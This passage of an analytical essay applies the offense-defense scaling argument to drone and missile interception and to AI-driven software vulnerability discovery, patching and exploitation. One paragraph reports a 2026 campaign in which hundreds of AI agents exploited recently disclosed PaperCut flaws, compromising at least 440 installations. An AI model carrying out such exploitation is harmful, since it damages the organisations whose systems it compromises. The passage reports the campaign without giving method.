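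Low prices have let Ukraine expand its use of interceptor drones rapidly. Its National Security and Defense Council reports that the country built 100,000 of them in a year and that more than 60% of their missions succeed. The success rate depends on what counts as a mission. In February 2026, interceptors flew 6,300 sorties and brought down just over 1,500 drones, or about one for every four sorties, according to Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*. Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months* reports that, according to Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov, the share of Shaheds shot down by interceptor drones had doubled in four months even as Russian launches rose by 35% a month.

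Russia then began using jet-powered Shaheds, which are much faster than the propeller-driven kind and leave interceptors less time to get into position. Katola (2026) reports in *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* that about a third of them evaded interception in October 2026. In the last full week of November, Ukraine shot down 77% of the jets and stopped 91% of the other drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). About 255 jets and 70 other drones got past the defenses. These figures imply that jets made up roughly 60% of the launches and that Ukraine stopped about 83% of all the drones.

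By December 6, Mykhailo Drapatyi, commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, put the share of Russia's jet-powered drones being shot down at 80% (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). He called even the remaining 20% an awful situation.

Ukraine has kept its interception rate against slower drones at around 90% through a year of very heavy attacks. This is better than a pessimist about air defense might have expected, and cheap interceptors are part of the reason. But at a constant 90%, the number of drones that get through still grows with the number launched, so the rate is not evidence of a defensive phase. Evidence of one would be a period in which both sides launched more drones of the same kinds and fewer attacking drones got through. The Ukrainian totals also include drones stopped by jamming, helicopters and other means,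 so they don't isolate the effect of interceptor drones, and they come from only one side of the war.

### More than one round

The missile formula leaves out successive waves, resupply and attacks on the launchers. These omissions matter less if Garfinkel and Dafoe are right that extra rounds would not usually change the pattern, but that is an untested guess.

Fighting in rounds can help either the attacker or the defender. Suppose the warship in the earlier example has 200 interceptors and faces 200 missiles. If all the missiles come at once, the ship fires one interceptor at each, and 40 missiles get through. If they come in two waves of 100 and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile in the first wave, 4 get through, but the ship has no interceptors left for the second wave, so the total is 104. Rounds can help the defender when it has time to see whether its first shots worked.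 Against 100 missiles, the ship can fire 100 interceptors and then fire again at only the 20 or so missiles that survive. About 4 missiles still get through, but the ship uses about 120 interceptors instead of 200.

In each version, making everything ten times larger produces ten times as many hits. Rounds change how much damage a given stock of missiles does, but not how damage grows with scale, so the guess looks right as long as everything grows in proportion.

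On the first day of the Iran war, Iran fired over 430 ballistic missiles, but by the second week it was firing fewer than 30 a day. Cicurel attributes the drop to strikes on launchers. Israeli officials said the number of launchers had fallen from about 300 on March 3 to 160 on March 11. Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran's missiles, two months into the war* (2026) treats this explanation as less certain, since Iran may also have been saving missiles or struggling to coordinate large salvos. If the strikes were responsible, some of the defender's most useful spending went on bombers and intelligence, which the formula does not count as defense. Striking launchers is less effective against drones, because a crew can launch a Shahed from a rail on a pickup truck and quickly drive away.

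Radars are a bottleneck for the defender. The United States has received only 13 of the radars that guide THAAD, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, and Iran hit at least one of them. Having ten times as many interceptors but the same number of radars would not make the defense ten times larger.

Resupply is also uneven. In March, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran could build 100 missiles a month while the United States could build six or seven interceptors (Semafor, *Gulf officials insist weapons systems are well stocked amid questions*, 2026). His interceptor figure can be right only for the scarcest types, since American factories were making about 50 Patriot interceptors a month. But CSIS expected that rebuilding stocks of the most heavily used munitions would take one to four years, and fighting resumed by July. Iran was launching less than it had before the ceasefire,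 but Park warned in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that thin stocks might force the defenders to take more risks in choosing which missiles to intercept.

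## What does the argument imply for AI-enabled conflict, and how has it held up?

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect scale to matter more as conflict becomes more automated, because programs and robots are easier to multiply than soldiers. Their most specific prediction is about AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. Such tools were still experimental in 2019, but by 2026 they were finding flaws in Firefox, the Linux kernel and much other widely used software.

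### Three ways technology can shift the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe three ways technology can affect the offense-defense balance. First, it can create a new form of conflict with its own balance, as computer networks did by making cyberattacks possible. Second, it can change the contest success function of an existing form of conflict, so that the same forces produce a different result. On the conventional view, an invading army of a given size could expect to do better with mid-nineteenth-century weapons than with early twentieth-century ones. Third, it can increase the investments that go into the function, either through economic growth that gives both sides more to spend or by making each dollar buy more capability.

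Writers on the offense-defense balance have mostly neglected the effect of larger investments. Garfinkel and Dafoe find this understandable, since most of the literature is about land invasions, and technology does not increase the number of soldiers as directly as it increases the number of software flaws discovered. New weapons also kept changing the contest success function, which could hide any effect of numbers. A few others, including Dominic Johnson and Niall MacKay, came close to the idea. Johnson and MacKay suggested that defense may be harder in fights between small societies, such as hunter-gatherer groups, than in wars between countries.

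AI makes it more important to consider investment levels because running another copy of a program usually costs little, and the cost falls as computing gets cheaper. If the price of finding a vulnerability falls a hundredfold, both sides can find a hundred times as many on the same budget, until there are few left to find. Effects of scale that once emerged too slowly to notice could then appear within a few years.

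In War on the Rocks, Garfinkel and Dafoe add that quantitative changes in force are easier to forecast than qualitative ones, a distinction they borrow from Samuel Huntington. A qualitative change introduces a new form of force, while a quantitative change expands an existing one. The dreadnought battleship was a qualitative change, and the race between Britain and Germany to build more dreadnoughts was a quantitative one. Both sides work out the tactics for a new weapon partly by trial and error in war, which limits what anyone can foresee. The effects of adding more of an existing weapon may follow regularities such as OD-scaling.

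Garfinkel and Dafoe grant that AI's greatest impact might still come from a qualitative change that nobody has foreseen. Qualitative and quantitative changes can also happen together. In the war in Ukraine, Russia introduced faster jet-powered drones while both sides were building more drones of every kind.

### The prediction about software flaws

The prediction rests on treating a better tool as a larger investment. If AI lets both sides find twice as many vulnerabilities with the same effort, the effect in the zero-day model is the same as doubling both sides' investments, A and D. All else equal, this helps the attacker until each side has found half the vulnerabilities, and helps the defender after that.

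Automated tools might overlap more than people do in the flaws they find. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that this would help the defender and could cancel out the attacker's early gain, so they call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. In the long run, they expect automation to favor defense decisively if the tools let defenders find a large majority of the vulnerabilities in their systems, faster than new ones appear.

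The evidence bears on the conditions and assumptions behind the forecast, such as whether defenders can find most flaws and whether they fix the ones they find. The forecast itself is ambiguous, so no outcome in the next few years could contradict it.

### Can defenders find nearly all the flaws?

Two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, gave a reason to doubt it. They modeled the rate of discovery as:

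R = C × t^(−α)

R is the number of vulnerabilities a searcher finds per week, t is the number of weeks spent searching, C sets the initial rate, and α measures how quickly the rate falls. The total number found levels off if α is above 1 and grows without limit if α is below 1.

In experiments with simple fuzzers, programs that feed software mutated inputs until it crashes, α is between 2 and 4. For people paid to report flaws through bug bounty programs, it is about 0.4. Using Lohn and Jackson's estimates of C, a fuzzer with an α of 3 would find about 40 vulnerabilities in a piece of software no matter how long it ran, while the bug bounty participants would find about 100 in the first year and more than 400 in ten years.

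Lohn and Jackson infer that AI that searches as creatively as people do might keep finding new flaws instead of exhausting them. They accept that the number of flaws must be finite, but they say human searchers have shown no sign of reaching the limit. But their curve includes only the flaws that one side finds, and having many obscure flaws left matters less if attackers also struggle to find them.

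Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026, is much more optimistic. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, had already fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148 after scanning the code with Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found.

Mozilla's engineers had seen no type of flaw that people could find but the new model could not, and none that an elite human researcher could not have found. They concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders would be able to find them all, because people design software like Firefox in modules that other people can understand. They add in a footnote that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and the complexity of bugs could grow at least as fast as the ability to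 find them.

The jump from 22 to 271 flaws found in Firefox is good evidence that the tools improved, but weaker evidence of how many flaws remain. If a later search with tools at least as good found far fewer, that would be evidence that Firefox was running out of them.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) shows precisely how new flaws matter. The paper is about attacks on AI systems, but the result is general. If the number of weaknesses is fixed, each has some minimum chance of discovery in every round of testing, and repairs work and last, the defender will eventually find and fix them all. With 300 weaknesses and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, the defender has at least a 95% chance of having done so after 870 rounds. If new weaknesses keep appearing, the defender may eventually fix every one but never reach a moment when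 none is left.

### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

Older evidence suggested that attackers and defenders rarely find the same vulnerabilities. A 2017 RAND study of zero-days supported Rescorla's argument on this point. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the study the most sophisticated analysis to date, though not conclusive, and suggested collecting data on how often automated tools find the same vulnerabilities.

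Some of that data appeared in 2026. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the security company Echo had three AI models search the same code from three widely used open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were each found by a single model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

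If the attacker used one of these models and the defender another, Echo's counts imply that the defender would find, on average, about 16% of the flaws the attacker found. If the two sides' finds were independent, as the zero-day model assumes, each would also have found about 16% of all the flaws, far below the 50% at which growth starts to favor the defender. This estimate is rough because it comes from one company's test of three projects. The true share of all flaws would be even lower if the three models tend to find the same easy ones.

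Chance explains part of the disagreement. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), AI models scanned the same code five times. Of the known flaws they found at least once, they found 85% in all five runs, but only 14% of their additional reports appeared in all five. Those additional reports may include false alarms, which would make agreement on real flaws look lower than it is.

Agreement is higher when the models are told where to look. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, gave ten inexpensive AI models the files containing 95 vulnerabilities that another AI system had already found. The best model found 65 of them in four attempts. When the models also had a short briefing on the code, 21 of the flaws were found by all ten models and 11 by none. Most of the 21 were in web applications, and nine of the 11 were in C code, the language of much basic internet infrastructure.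 *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) also tested low-level C code, with six flaws linked to Claude Mythos. Three other models, again given the right files, found two, one and none of them.

Software maintainers have had a very different experience. Willy Tarreau, a developer quoted by Willison (2026), said that reports to the Linux kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. He said the list now received duplicate reports of the same bug from different people every day, which had never happened before. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of people finding "the same things with the same tools", according to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*. The Linux kernel's *security bugs* guide now requires anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend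 to find such bugs at once, often on the same day.

Two searchers can find few of the same flaws even when a larger group finds many duplicates. If each searcher has a 16% chance of finding a given flaw, ten independent searchers have about an 83% chance that at least one of them finds it. The real figure would be lower because flaws differ in difficulty, as the 11 flaws that every model missed in *HoF-Bench* suggest. In the 2019 model, ten researchers who report what they find count as one defender, with much better coverage than any of them alone.

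Such a large increase in reports would produce more duplicates even if everyone searched at random, so the duplicates don't prove that AI has raised discovery correlation. A better test would compare AI tools with people searching the same code.

### Finding a flaw is only the first step

In the zero-day model, a vulnerability stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a patch and users have to install it first. In the data that Lohn and Jackson used, developers had written 78% of patches before anyone disclosed the flaw, but it took about 100 days for half of the affected systems to install a typical patch. For flaws disclosed before a patch existed, they estimated that the share of systems open to attack peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year.

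Faster installation would therefore help much more than faster patch-writing. If a patch is ready on the first day and attackers can exploit the flaw at once, 81% of systems are still exposed after 30 days and 50% after 100 at the usual pace of installation. If users installed patches five times as fast, 35% would be exposed after 30 days and 3% after 100.

In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, assuming they can patch the flaws and get the patches to users quickly. This is usually possible for browsers, but Schneier points out in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that it isn't for many other products. Internet-connected appliances and industrial equipment often run old software that no security team maintains, and some of it can't be patched. He expects attackers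 to concentrate on these products if defenders can find flaws in old software but can't reliably fix them.

AI can also write patches, but it has struggled with difficult ones. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two mid-2026 models on six complex vulnerabilities. Only 26% of attempts fully fixed the flaw without materially changing how the software behaved. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler notes that a later review criticized the test, partly because some prompts told the AI to apply the wrong fix. The reviewers found that 86% of the patches blocked the exploit supplied with the test, which is a weaker standard than a complete repair.

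Maintainers may spend more time deciding which vulnerability reports matter than fixing the bugs. Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, writes that each report to curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, takes hours or days to assess, while the fix is usually quick.

Attackers already exploit the delay. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The agents took under four hours to first run code on a victim's system, and the campaign compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. The defender had already found these flaws, so they were not zero-days in the 2019 paper's sense.

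Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model can accommodate all this if a vulnerability counts as "covered" only once the patch is installed. Defensive saturation then requires nearly every user to update, which is much harder than finding every flaw.

### Defenders who do not keep up

OD-scaling describes what happens when both sides invest more. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many firms will not increase their investment. They accept the 2019 article's mechanism for companies like Google, which watch for new threats and can afford to respond, but explain why it is misleading for what they call trailing-edge organizations. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

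Neglecting security could make sense while skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection by making each additional attack cheaper. They also note that firms tend to increase security spending only after a successful attack.

An attacker's extra investment can leave a firm worse off without changing the offense-defense balance. In the zero-day formula, with 10 vulnerabilities and the defender's effort fixed at 1, an attacker who raises its effort from 1 to 10 can expect 9 zero-days instead of 0.9. Neither ratio-for-success nor success-from-a-ratio changes, because both depend on the defender's investment, which stays the same.

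Firms don't have to find every flaw themselves, since a supplier that fixes its software protects every customer who updates. Murphy and Stone accept that some protection spreads this way, but many firms also run custom software that no supplier checks for them.

### When both sides get faster

The zero-day model assumes a fixed stock of vulnerabilities and does not include time. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models unpatched vulnerabilities as a queue that changes over time. New vulnerabilities join the queue, and each one leaves when the defender patches it or an attacker exploits it.

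In one of their examples, 5 vulnerabilities arrive per unit of time and attackers exploit 2.06. If AI makes arrivals, patching and exploitation all four times as fast, the steady-state size of the attack surface stays the same, but attackers exploit 8.24 vulnerabilities per unit of time. If AI speeds up everything except patching, they exploit 13.23.

Yun and colleagues say exploits can rise more than proportionally even when both sides speed up equally. In this example the rise is only proportional. Exploits increase fourfold, from 2.06 to 8.24, because new vulnerabilities arrive four times as fast and attackers still exploit about 41% of them. If arrivals stayed at 5, the faster defender would have twice the patching capacity it needed. In another of their examples, a defender with that much spare capacity suffers almost no exploits.

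In Cosandal and colleagues' model, each unpatched flaw attracts attackers, who attract more attackers, and each attacker exploits the flaw and leaves. They find that the expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the growth rate of the attacker population is below both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and the defender's spare patching capacity. Spare capacity is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. The first two rows below are their example, and the last two apply their formula to other assumptions.

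| What doubles | Growth rate of attackers | Defender's discovery rate | Spare patching capacity | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Attraction of attackers, discovery and patching | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Unlimited |
| The same, plus the speed at which attackers exploit a flaw and leave | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| All of these, plus the arrival of new flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

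Cosandal and colleagues conclude that equal improvements on both sides can make security much worse, because the attackers' growth overtakes discovery. That result depends on holding the speed of exploitation fixed. If that speed also doubles, the same improvements cut exploits by about four-fifths. If new flaws also arrive twice as fast, the defender is no better or worse off than before the changes. Garfinkel and Dafoe made their long-run prediction conditional on the rate at which new flaws appear, which AI-written code could raise.

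Defenders may also have more systems to protect. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) models a defender who has to spread effort across many attack surfaces. If a warning on one surface doesn't help detect attacks on the others, the defense of each can become negligible as their number grows. If the defender can use every warning everywhere, the number of surfaces no longer matters. This kind of correlation differs from the one in the zero-day model, but it also helps the defender.

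### Who has gained so far?

Assessments of AI's overall effect on cybersecurity still differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that AI favors attackers, because they need only one weakness and many organizations fail at basic security. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports competitions in which AI agents attacked and defended live systems. When defenders had to keep their services running, neither side had a statistically significant advantage, though attackers had only 15 minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the question as open and says the answer depends partly on who gets access to the most capable models.

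There is little data on real attacks. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) describes a July 2026 report by the security firm VulnCheck, which found that attackers had exploited 1% of the vulnerabilities known to have been discovered with AI. One of the firm's researchers concluded that, for now, AI was helping people find vulnerabilities more than carry out attacks. The figure is encouraging for defenders, but it can't include flaws that attackers have found with AI and kept secret, which are the ones counted in the zero-day model.
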